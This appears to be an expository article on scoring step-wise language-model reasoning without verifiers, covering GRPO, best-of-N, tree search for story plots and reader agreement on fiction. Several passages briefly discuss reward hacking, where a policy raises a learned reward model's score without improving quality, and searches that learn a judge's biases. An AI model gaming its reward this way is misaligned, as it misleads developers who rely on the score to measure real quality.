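# Reward signals for step-wise reasoning where no verifier exists: learned reward models and language-model critics

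## Steps, rewards and verifiers

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. These models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate work before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers have two main ways to improve that work. In search, the model produces several complete or partial attempts, and the developers score them and keep the best. In reinforcement learning, each attempt receives a score, and training changes the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the scores track quality poorly, they will steer the search or the training towards something other than quality.

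In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward by comparing an answer with a known result or by running the code. Many other tasks have no such check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists creative writing, open-ended question answering and complex interactions with software as examples.

Two small tasks are enough to define the terms. The first, an example from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The answer is 14. The second is to write a story of about 600 words in which two sisters clear out their late father's garage.

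### Policies, rollouts and rewards

The policy is the language model that writes the answer. The term comes from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as the rule by which an agent chooses an action in a given state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is whatever it writes next. A rollout, called a "trajectory" in older literature, is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. Because sampling involves chance, the same prompt yields different rollouts. For example, one attempt at the fraction ends at 14, another makes an algebra mistake and ends at 7, and four requests for the garage story produce four different stories.

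A step is one unit of a rollout. In the fraction problem the natural unit is a line:

- call the numerator x;
- the denominator is then 3x − 7;
- so x/(3x − 7) = 2/5;
- so 5x = 2(3x − 7);
- so 5x = 6x − 14;
- so x = 14.

Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start each step on a new line, which made the boundaries easy for software to find. Fiction has no equally obvious unit, so the developer has to choose one. A step might be a paragraph or a plot event (the sisters find a receipt for a car that neither of them remembers). Even in mathematics, the definition of a step is unsettled. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) list it among the open difficulties in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Some methods score every token, while others merge neighbouring steps.

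A reward is a single number given to an attempt or a step, which search or training tries to raise. It may combine several criteria. If a scorer judges the garage story well observed but its ending weak, the policy receives only an overall score, such as 6.

An outcome reward is given once, for the finished attempt. The rollout that ends at 14 gets 1 and the rollout that ends at 7 gets 0. Process rewards are given to individual steps, and they can conflict with the outcome reward. Suppose a rollout wrongly expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7, concludes that x = 7, and then doubles the result because the numerator of 2/5 is 2, which gives 14. An outcome reward based on the answer gives full marks, whereas a scorer of steps should mark down both the expansion and the doubling. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their own automatic grading makes this error of rewarding faulty reasoning. To get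 step scores, they paid people to label each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a model, called a process reward model, to predict the labels.

A partial rollout also has a value, which is the expected final reward of the attempts that continue from it. It can be estimated at the line 5x = 2(3x − 7) by having the policy finish the solution ten times from there. If eight of the ten end at 14, and a correct ending earns 1, the value is about 0.8. Liu and colleagues point out that a logically correct step does not necessarily make the right answer more likely. For example, squaring both sides of the equation here would be valid algebra but would make the rest of the problem harder. Value also depends on the policy, since a stronger model would finish more of the ten attempts correctly from the same line. For the story, the value of an opening paragraph is the average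 reward of the complete stories that the policy would write from it, which presupposes some way of scoring a complete story.

### Training on answers that a program can check

A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer against a fixed standard, such as a known result or a test suite. Training that takes its rewards from a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its recipe kept the objective of earlier training on human preferences but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. Others had already trained models on checked answers in mathematics alone, and *Tulu 3* extended the method to a general-purpose model.

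*ReSyn* (2026) describes the loop. The training software draws a question, and the policy writes a group of candidate solutions. The verifier returns 1 for each solution that passes and 0 for each that fails. An update then shifts the model's parameters to make the passing solutions more likely and the failing ones less likely, and the next round begins with the altered policy. For the fraction problem, the loop needs the number 14 but no worked solution. The policy must reach 14 at least now and then, because the update has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, says the method's main difficulty is that successes may be rare, although the rewards contain little noise.

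Verifiers are often quite crude in practice. For grade-school word problems, the Tulu team's program extracted the last number in the rollout and compared it with the known answer, giving a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Their 8-billion-parameter model's score on the test set for those problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 per cent, probably because it had little room to improve. The team also tried adding a learned reward model's scores to the verifier's, but the results were noisier than with the verifier alone.

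In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied the method at larger scale, training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it human-written solutions. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could check it. For programming contests, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the model's code. A second reward, added with equal weight, covered the format of the response. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates, for a total of more than five million rollouts. People could not have marked them all, so the reward had to be computed automatically.

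### Turning rewards into updates

DeepSeek's training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward of 6 is good if the policy usually gets 4 but bad if it usually gets 8, so the optimiser uses the advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout did than expected, rather than the raw reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before GRPO, gets the expected reward from a second neural network that estimates value. This network is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds heavily to memory and computation. (Reinforcement-learning papers call this network a critic, but in work on judging text the word usually means a language model that explains its verdicts.) GRPO replaces the network's estimate with the average reward of several rollouts that the policy writes for the same prompt.

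For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean of the rewards in the group and s is their standard deviation. Suppose that the policy writes four versions of the garage story, and that some scorer, never mind for now what kind, gives them 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4. The squared deviations are 4, 0, 0 and 4, their average is 2, and the standard deviation is the square root of 2, about 1.41.

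| Story | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | −1.41 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | +2 | +1.41 |

The update makes the text of story D more likely and the text of story A less likely, and the reward does not push B or C in either direction. *OR Else* (2026) cautions that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four gives advantages of ±1.22.

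With an outcome reward, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, including those in Story D's best and worst sentences. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for process rewards, which normalises the step scores across the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. In both versions, the objective limits how far a single update can change a token's probability and penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

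Some consequences of the formula matter a good deal once the rewards no longer come from a verifier. The formula gives rare results more weight. If one of 16 attempts at the fraction succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9, but if 15 succeed, each of them gets only about +0.26. If all 16 succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no signal. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adopts a variant that discards prompts that produce such groups and samples others in their place.

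The scale of the rewards, by contrast, does not affect the advantages, so a verifier that gives 10 or 0 yields the same advantages as one that gives 1 or −1. A scorer who is uniformly generous to the stories does no harm, since only differences within the group count. But rewards of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 produce exactly the advantages in the table above. If the four stories are equally good and the scorer's marks vary by a tenth of a point only because of noise, the update is as large as it would be for a real difference.

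### Checkers, learned predictors and judges

The word "verifier" is confusing because researchers use it for almost anything that returns a verdict. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) meant a trained model that estimates whether a solution is correct, which they used to pick the best of many candidates. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists as verifiers exact string matching, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, running code against test cases, and a language model instructed to answer yes or no. These are worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways.

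A checker, which is a verifier in the strict sense, applies a standard that exists before the rollout does. It can still make mistakes if the standard is incomplete or the program misreads the answer. For example, a test that looks at the last number would fail a rollout that correctly concludes that the numerator is 14 "and the fraction is 14/35". The Tulu team had this kind of problem when evaluating models on competition mathematics and resorted to extracting the answer in three different ways, which sometimes moved reported scores by as much as 10 points. A developer can fix such errors by inspecting the rule and repairing it.

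A learned predictor is a model trained on many verdicts to estimate what the next one would be. *DeepSeekMath* distinguishes a reward called "Rule", which tests whether the answer is correct, from one called "Model", which comes from a reward model trained on the rule's verdicts. For the fraction problem, the rule compares the solution's answer with 14. The reward model scores the solution without the answer key, so it can also score problems that have no key and, if trained on step labels, solutions that are only half written. However, it can misjudge a solution that the rule would have graded correctly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes program checks for individual steps, so that each step is "checked rather than predicted". It argues that process reward models bring back the opacity and the openness to gaming that checked answers had removed.

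A learned predictor can be trained on verdicts that don't come from a rule. According to Lambert, a reward model is usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair preferred to the other. A model trained on readers' choices between stories would estimate which version of the garage story readers would choose. The only way to check that estimate would be to ask more readers.

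A judge is a language model prompted with instructions, the task and one or more responses, and it returns a score or a preference. It may not have been trained on verdicts about the task, in which case its standard for a good story comes from its general training and the wording of the prompt. Developers also train language models specifically for judging, so the boundary between judges and learned predictors is not sharp. A judge can also be close to a checker. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, the judge receives the correct answer along with the policy's answer and decides whether the policy's answer is right. This leaves much less room for opinion, but it requires a correct answer, which the garage story does not have.

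For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek's developers used rules instead of learned reward models. In their experience, learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for. For tasks such as writing, where they found dependable rewards hard to construct, they relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred updates. Jia and colleagues describe a range of tasks with mathematics and code at one end, questions with less structured answers in the middle, and creative writing and extended dialogue at the other end. Search and training still need a reward for every rollout in creative writing and extended dialogue, where there is no verifier to supply it.

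## Where step-wise reasoning uses a score

Every method of search or training has at least one point where the program compares rewards and acts on the result. The rest of the procedure works as easily for a story as for an equation. A policy can write 16 versions of the garage story, or branch after every paragraph, with no information about which version is better. The methods differ in how often they use the reward and in whether they need it only for finished attempts or also for partial ones.

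### Best-of-N selection and beam search

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N complete attempts, a scorer scores each one, and the program returns the attempt with the highest score. The program uses the scores only to make this choice. Cobbe and colleagues selected answers to word problems this way, with their trained model as the scorer.

If a scorer gives all 16 versions of the garage story the same mark, the program returns whichever version its tie-breaking rule selects. If the marks are random, each version has a one-in-sixteen chance of being chosen. In both cases the chosen story is on average no better than a single attempt, but it takes 16 times the computation. Random marks are harder to notice because the highest mark still rises with the number of attempts, so a rising best score doesn't prove that the stories have improved. If marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1,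 the expected highest mark from N attempts is N/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one attempt and about 0.94 for 16.

Best-of-N uses as much computation on a hopeless attempt as on a promising one, while beam search drops the hopeless ones earlier. At each step, the program extends each of b partial texts in k ways, scores the results and keeps the best b. With b = 2 and k = 3, it would compare six versions of the garage story after every paragraph and drop four. In ordinary text generation, the score is the probability that the policy assigns to the text, which takes no extra computation. But Materzok (2025) argues in *COS(M+O)S* that the likeliest continuations in fiction tend to be formulaic. Developers who want better stories therefore need an estimate of how much a partial text is worth, called its value.

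### Tree of Thoughts

Chess programs such as Deep Blue evaluated positions with hand-written rules, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, used a trained network. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, gave the job to the language model that was solving the problem. Their "thought" is a step whose size the developer chooses. It should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for the model to judge its prospects. The breadth-first version is a form of beam search, and the lines in bold use the scores:

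1. Start with the task as the only partial solution.
2. Have the policy write k possible next thoughts for each partial solution.
3. Have the model evaluate each extended solution.
4. **Keep the b solutions with the highest scores.**
5. Repeat from line 2 until the step limit.
6. **Write the final answer from the highest-scoring solution.**

A depth-first version of Tree of Thoughts follows the most promising branch to its end and abandons any branch whose score does not exceed a threshold. If every branch had the same score, the search would abandon all of them or none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines Tree of Thoughts by five components, two of which, the evaluator and the value function, supply the score.

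The method's best-known result comes from the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed one equation at a time and labelled each resulting position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It solved 74 per cent of 100 fairly hard puzzles when five positions were kept at each step, 45 per cent when one was kept, and 4 per cent with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. About 60 per cent of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation, so there was a lot to gain from discarding bad openings. The labels were estimates of a fact, namely whether the remaining numbers, such as 4, 4 and 10, could make 24.

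The creative-writing task had no such fact to score against. For each of 100 tasks, Yao and colleagues drew four random sentences and asked for a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in one of those sentences. The single intermediate thought was a short writing plan, and GPT-4 produced five plans per task. Since coherence is hard to score directly, they proposed that the model compare the plans and vote for the most promising. The program scores each vote as 1 for the winning plan and 0 for the others.

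The researchers used GPT-4 again to compare the finished passages with those from simpler methods, averaging five scores out of 10 for each passage. The five scores were usually close, with a standard deviation of about 0.56, but this shows only that GPT-4 scored consistently. Some of the authors also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. The paper reports better results than the baselines on both creative writing and the puzzles. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of such techniques, repeats the finding and adds that the method uses a lot of computation. The experiment is old by current standards, and GPT-4 wrote, selected and scored the passages in the writing task, so the authors' own blind comparison was the only check that didn't rely on the model.

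### Monte Carlo tree search

Unlike breadth-first search, which never returns to a branch it has dropped, Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and repeatedly chooses which part to explore next. In Materzok's version, each round starts at the root and follows the most promising branch to a node that can still be expanded. The policy proposes new plot actions there, a second model writes what happens next, and a scorer evaluates the result. The program then adds the score to the running total of every branch on the path and updates each branch's mean.

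Scores enter at two lines, namely the choice of branch and the update of the means. The usual rule for the choice is to take the branch with the largest value of

mean score + c √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to its parent and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely visited, so a branch with a few unlucky scores gets another chance. Take three openings for the garage story, with c = 0.5 and 20 visits in all:

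| Opening | Visits | Mean score | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sisters argue over the key | 10 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| They find a receipt for an unknown car | 5 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| A neighbour offers to help | 5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

The rule picks the receipt, although the argument has the higher mean. Suppose the next plot event from the receipt scores only 0.25. The receipt then has a total score of 3.00 over six visits, up from 2.75 over five, and its mean drops to 0.50. The right-hand column becomes 0.88, 0.86 and 0.79, so the search returns to the argument.

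If the scorer gave 0.1 extra for ornate prose, which only the argument in the table has, the argument's mean would be 0.70 and its total 0.97, so the rule would pick it over the receipt. The exploration term would eventually bring the search back to the receipt, but the receipt would get far fewer visits from then on because the gap between the means would have grown from 0.05 to 0.15.

How much a given bias matters depends on the search settings. *BiT-MCTS* (Li, Zhang and Wan, 2026) uses the same rule with 2 ln N in place of ln N. The totals are then 0.99, 1.10 and 0.95, and the bonus for ornate prose lifts the argument only to 1.09, just below the highest total of 1.10. Giving exploration more weight makes the search less sensitive to the scorer, whether the scorer is biased or accurate.

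### What an uninformative score does

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses the score to compute the advantage. A constant reward gives no signal, as when every attempt in a GRPO group succeeds. Random rewards still produce full-sized updates, which change the model every round even though they roughly cancel over time.

| Method | Line that uses the score | If the score is constant | If the score is random |
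|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Choice of the final attempt | A tie, broken arbitrarily | A lottery |
| Beam search, breadth-first Tree of Thoughts | Choice of the partial texts to keep | A tie at every step | A lottery at every step |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Choice of branch, update of means | Visits spread evenly over the branches | Early luck decides which branches grow |
| GRPO | Computation of the advantage | No signal | Noise |

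In *Narrative Studio*, Ghaffari and Hokamp (2025) came close to testing scored selection against random selection in fiction. They took 20 openings from old children's books and extended each to ten events. Their baselines generated several possible next events and picked one at random, while the tree search used a language model's scores to help choose. All four versions of the tree search beat all the baselines on each of seven criteria, including consistency and character behaviour. The judge was o1, a stronger OpenAI model than the one that wrote the stories. The tree search also looked a few events ahead before scoring, which the baselines did not, so the scores may not account for the whole difference. And since language models did both the scoring and the judging, the result shows that one model's scores predict another's ratings, which may differ from readers' judgments.

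### Searching for better plots

Materzok applied Monte Carlo tree search to story plots, using a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to propose plot actions and write them out. Each story was an outline of 32 bullet points. A small learned classifier scored plots by estimating the probability that they belonged to the "good" class. Human judges had labelled most of its training stories. Materzok added stories by weaker language models to the "bad" class, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise those models' output.

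The classifier never sees the plot itself. It works from 14 measurements of the text, and most of these rest on surprisal, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a token. A token with a probability of 1 in 16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. Materzok's "curiosity index" gives each token a score of

exp(−(S − 4)² / (2 × 0.6²))

where S is its surprisal, and averages the scores over the story. A token at 4 bits scores 1, a token at 5 bits scores about 0.25, and a token that the model thought as likely as not scores practically nothing. The idea is that readers enjoy moderate surprise. The figure of 4 bits comes from tuning the index to separate good stories from bad ones with one particular language model, and for a smaller model the best setting was about 10 bits. Another measurement, of coherence, is the average similarity between all pairs of sentences.

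The classifier separated good from bad fairly well on stories outside its training data, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of 0.82 out of 1. It did worse on less complete stories, so the search scored plots only once they were half finished. An opening's value therefore came only from the scores of its later continuations.

After 100 rounds of search on each of 18 prompts, the best plots scored higher than the early ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because the best score found so far can only go up, even with a random scorer. The outside checks are more useful:

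- GPT-4o rated the best plots 0.59 standard deviations above plots that the same small model wrote in one pass. With a p-value of 0.09, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 11.
- OpenAI's o1 compared the same two sets in pairs and put the searched plots 1.5 standard deviations ahead, a statistically significant difference.
- Eight acquaintances of Materzok compared the search's highest-scoring finished plot with its lowest-scoring one, for four prompts. They agreed with the classifier in 20 of 30 choices.

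Coin tosses would give 20 or more agreements out of 30 about one time in twenty, and these choices were not independent, since the same people judged the same few pairs. The human test also checked only how the classifier ranked plots from within the search. No human reader compared the searched plots with ordinary ones, so the evidence that search improved the stories comes only from GPT-4o and o1. Materzok calls the absolute quality modest and warns that the index may undervalue gentle genres such as comfort fiction.

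Materzok also used the search results to train the policy, fine-tuning it after each set of six prompts to prefer the plot actions with high mean scores. The tuned policies found high-scoring plots in fewer rounds. The policy thus learned the classifier's preferences through the search, and would have learned any mistakes in them too.

For Chinese fiction, Li and colleagues used a prompted language model as the scorer. Their system takes a theme such as "memory", invents a central conflict and writes the climax first. One tree search then works forwards from the climax to the ending, and another works backwards to the events that led to the climax. Each time the search adds an event, the scorer reads the whole outline so far and marks it on ten criteria, including consistency, character, theme, readability and creativity. The program sums the marks and rescales the total to between 0 and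 10. The look-ahead also uses this score, accepting a further event only if the score does not fall.

A judge that scores from 0 to 10 has a lot of influence on the search because the search rule, unlike GRPO, does not divide out the scale of the rewards. Li and colleagues set c to 0.5, as in the garage example. If the three openings had means of 6.0, 5.5 and 4.0, their formula as printed would give totals of about 6.4, 6.0 and 4.5, and the search would follow the highest mean.

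Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 themes with three different models as writers. A separate judge, Qwen3-Max, compared four stories per theme and chose the best on each of ten criteria. One story came from the new system, two from rival systems (one an adapted Narrative Studio), and one from the writer model alone. The new system won 45 to 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The best rival won 17 to 32 per cent.

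Li and colleagues then had eight people with literary training, six graduate students and two schoolteachers, rank stories on 20 themes from three of the systems. The new system came first 43.8 per cent of the time on average, against 30.0 per cent for Narrative Studio and 26.2 per cent for the third system. This is better human evidence than Materzok's because the readers compared whole systems. The new system's stories were much longer than the others, which may have helped it, but it stayed ahead on most criteria when the researchers kept all stories between 3,000 and 5,000 words.

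In the human rankings, the new system led clearly on character, plot structure and theme, but readers preferred Narrative Studio on creativity (37.5 against 31.7 per cent) and narrative complexity. Creativity made up only a tenth of the reward, and several of the other criteria favour a clear and consistent plot, so the search may have produced roughly what the judge was asked to score.

Li and colleagues also compared the full system with reduced versions. The version that used beam search instead of tree search lost 65.5 per cent of the comparisons, the version that used best-of-N lost 69.5 per cent, and the version with no search lost 93.5 per cent. Having some scored selection therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm. But a version without the later refinement stage, in which a model criticises the outline in words and edits it, lost 94 per cent, so a good part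 of the improvement came from a stage that uses no score.

### Training with a final score only

Reinforcement learning can work without scores for steps, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek's developers had tried process rewards and tree search but gave up on both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts their reasons. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also thought that using a learned model to score steps inevitably led to reward hacking, and that retraining this model complicated the rest of training.

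For the tree search, the developers had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, and a pre-trained value model guided the search for answers. They trained both the policy and the value model on what the search found, then repeated the process. The policy did not keep improving because they could not train a value model that judged partial reasoning well enough.

The developers failed to get good step scores in these cases, but they still had a reliable score for the finished answer. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that a process reward model was good at ranking finished responses and guiding search, but that its benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation. R1 is the best-known case of training without learned rewards, but its developers used them when training went beyond mathematics and code. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*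 (2024), the final stage of R1's training covered general tasks as well as reasoning and added rewards from a learned model of preferences.

There is a theoretical argument that outcome scores are enough. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a set of recorded attempts, each with H steps and a known total reward but no rewards for single steps. They fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, choosing it so that the step rewards in each attempt add up as nearly as possible to the known total. A training algorithm can then use the fitted rewards as if someone had labelled the steps. For any policy, the fitted rewards misstate its true expected reward by at most a constant times

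H^1.5 × √(C × log(K/δ) / M)

where M is the number of recorded attempts, K is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. Four times as many attempts halve the bound. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy makes some step in some state more common than it was in the recorded data.

Surprisingly, C in the theorem compares single steps. The obvious analysis would compare whole attempts, which can give an exponentially larger ratio. With the single-step ratio, outcome data is about as informative as step-labelled data, up to factors that grow as a power of H. The result also holds when people have only said which of two whole attempts they prefer, which is how stories are usually judged.

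The smaller measure helps when different attempts pass through the same state, as when different chess games reach the same position. For text, if the state is everything written so far, each complete story ends in its own state and the two measures are equal. Guarantees for step-labelled data also depend on the smaller measure, so outcome data would still be no worse, but neither guarantee would be strong.

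The theorem also assumes that the recorded totals are correct. They are, or nearly so, for the fraction problem. For the garage story, the totals would be scores from a judge or a reward model, and the fitting procedure would spread any errors in those scores across the paragraphs. Outcome-only training therefore removes the need to score an unfinished story, but a judge or reward model must still score the finished one.

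### Criticism in words instead of a number

A few methods seem to need no score. Majority voting, for example, samples many answers to the same question from the policy and returns the most common one. Yao and colleagues point out that this works only when there are few possible answers. Forty attempts at the fraction problem may well agree on 14, but forty garage stories will all be different.

Self-Refine is a more serious candidate. The model writes a draft, criticises it in words, uses the criticism to revise it, and repeats. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a method in which the only feedback is a numerical reward. The model writes an attempt and receives a reward, and the next prompt contains all the earlier attempts with their rewards. The model is instructed either to try something completely different or to beat its best attempts so far. Its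 parameters never change, so any improvement must come from the prompt.

They reused the creative-writing task from Tree of Thoughts, with 100 problems and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the writer. The reward was a coherence mark from 1 to 10, and GPT-4.1 gave that too, comparing each passage with a fixed reference text. After 50 rounds, an automatic judge compared the outputs in pairs, with a correction for length. Passages from the scalar method won against these alternatives:

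| Alternative | Feedback it used | Win rate of the scalar method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Criticism in words | 86.3% |
| Reflexion | Written reflections based on the same reward | 59.5% |
| Best-of-N, 50 attempts | The same reward, for selection only | 93.8% |

The margin over Reflexion, which had the reward as well as words, is much smaller than the margin over Self-Refine, which had only words. This suggests that the reward itself was useful. Performance also fell when Song and colleagues set every reward to zero, which tests the constant case from earlier on a real model. Best-of-N may have done poorly because several of the 50 attempts could easily share the top mark on a ten-point scale, making the choice among them arbitrary.

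The score helped, which is surprising because the same model wrote the passages and scored them. Song and colleagues appeal to the common belief that evaluating is easier than writing. Their results on the Game of 24, where a program checked the final answers, give this some support. Scalar prompting solved 90 per cent of the puzzles and Self-Refine solved 47 per cent, again with GPT-4.1 as its own scorer.

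The advantage on creative writing may be specific to GPT-4.1, however. When Song and colleagues repeated the test on open models, Self-Refine's verbal criticism did nearly as well as the scalar method on most of them. With the scalar method's score fixed at 50, Self-Refine scored 46.0 with Qwen3-32B, 45.5 with Llama 4 Maverick and 52.0 with Microsoft's Phi-4, but only 30.2 with Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode. Because Self-Refine was slightly ahead with Phi-4, their statement that the scalar method wins in all settings is too strong.

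Even so, Self-Refine does not remove the need to compare drafts. In a similar method that Yao and colleagues used as a baseline, the model stops revising when it judges the passage "perfectly coherent", and that judgment is a score with two values. Song and colleagues simply took Self-Refine's fiftieth draft. When they ran it for another 50 rounds, its coherence marks levelled off and then fell, probably because the prompt had grown long. A developer who wanted the best draft instead of the last one would have to rank the drafts.

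## Why creative writing has no verifier

### From exact answers to fiction

A finer version of Jia and colleagues' range of tasks shows what is lost on the way from mathematics to fiction.

| Task | What settles whether an answer is good | What is lost compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer, such as the fraction problem | Comparison with 14 | |
| Code with tests | Running the program on chosen inputs | Completeness, since a faulty program passes if no test covers the fault |
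| Written proof | A reader who follows every inference | Automatic checking, unless someone translates the proof into a formal language |
| Question with a reference answer, such as why ice floats | Comparison of meaning with a model answer | The option of checking each inference, since a correct explanation may differ from the reference |
| Health advice | Medical facts, and judgement about the person asking | The reference answer, since good advice varies with the person |
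| Fiction | Readers' responses | Facts that could overrule the readers |

Health advice depends on facts, so a recommendation to take a dangerous dose is wrong no matter how many patients like it. There is no comparable fact that would make a reader wrong to find a story dull.

A task's place in the table depends on both its subject and what the developer wants to know. For example, a program can check whether a formal proof is valid, but it can't determine which of two valid proofs a mathematician would rather read. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which answers people accepted on a mathematics website. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random accepted answer above a random unaccepted one, so guessing scores 0.5. Programs that checked correctness scored at most 0.55, while criteria stated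 in words, such as brevity and the absence of logical jumps, scored about 0.65.

### Four obstacles in fiction

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single prompt can inspire countless valid stories. One version of the garage story may be a farce about who gets the lawnmower, and another a quiet piece in which the sisters leave the last box unopened. Variety alone does not rule out a verifier. Countless programs can sort a list, and one set of tests can check them all because every correct program produces the same sorted list. The two versions of the garage story share no such result for a test to check.

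There is also no reference answer to match. A developer could pick one excellent story and reward resemblance to it, which is roughly how the older measures BLEU and ROUGE work, by counting the word sequences a text shares with a reference. If the quiet piece were the reference, a clumsy paraphrase of it would score well and the farce would score close to zero. Rewarding resemblance to an existing text also works against originality, which *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (Wang, Que et al., 2025) lists with emotional resonance and coherence among the qualities on which people judge creative writing.

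A story's quality is a property of the whole, so good paragraphs need not make a good story. A proof, by contrast, is valid if every step is valid. Suppose each of five paragraphs about the garage contains a striking metaphor for grief. Any one of the metaphors might improve the story, but all five together would probably overwhelm it. A writer consulted for *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) called unity "the difference between several pages of writing and a PIECE of writing".

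Qualities of a whole text are also harder to put into instructions. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one language model label texts according to a concept and a second model reconstruct the instruction from the labels, for about 1,200 concepts. The concepts that the models could already convey mostly depended on local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Concepts such as the coherence of a story's world depend on the structure of the whole text, and the researchers expect these may need stronger models.

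Finally, the value of a step may depend on text that the policy has not yet written. The line 5x = 6x − 14 is correct as soon as it is written, but the value of the paragraph about the receipt for an unknown car depends on the rest of the story. The receipt is a well-planted clue if the sisters learn at the end that their father bought the car for the daughter who had stopped speaking to him, and a loose end if nobody mentions the car again. Estimating the paragraph's value from the policy's own continuations therefore depends on how well that policy follows up its clues.

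### How far readers agree

If readers agreed closely, their shared verdict could stand in for a fixed standard. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two answers are equally common, two readers who guess will agree half the time. A kappa of 0.4 then means agreement on 70 per cent of items, and a kappa of 0.1 means agreement on 55 per cent.

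For *Art or Artifice?*, eight writing experts proposed measures of creativity, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels "natural and earned". Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and trained writers, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve came from the *New Yorker*, and three language models of the time wrote the other 36 from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts read each story without knowing who had written it.

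The experts' agreement on individual tests, measured by kappa, averaged 0.41. It was highest, at 0.66, for original themes and for multiple levels of meaning. It was lowest, at 0.27, for coherence and for the balance of scene and summary, although coherence sounds like one of the more objective qualities. The experts agreed better on the number of tests passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between their counts.

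The wide range of quality among the stories probably raised that correlation. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7 per cent of the tests on average, and the models' stories passed between 9 and 30 per cent. Sixteen attempts by one policy at one prompt would be much closer in quality, and experts would presumably find them harder to rank consistently.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of expert and ordinary readers. Writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree and language models wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The models worked either from a prompt alone or after further training on the author's complete works. In blind pairs of one human and one machine excerpt, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose the one they thought was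 better written.

| Machine text | Readers | Kappa | Chose the machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA-trained | 0.41 | about 27% |
| Prompted | General | 0.08 | about 57% |
| Further trained | MFA-trained | 0.67 | 58% |
| Further trained | General | 0.12 | 70% |

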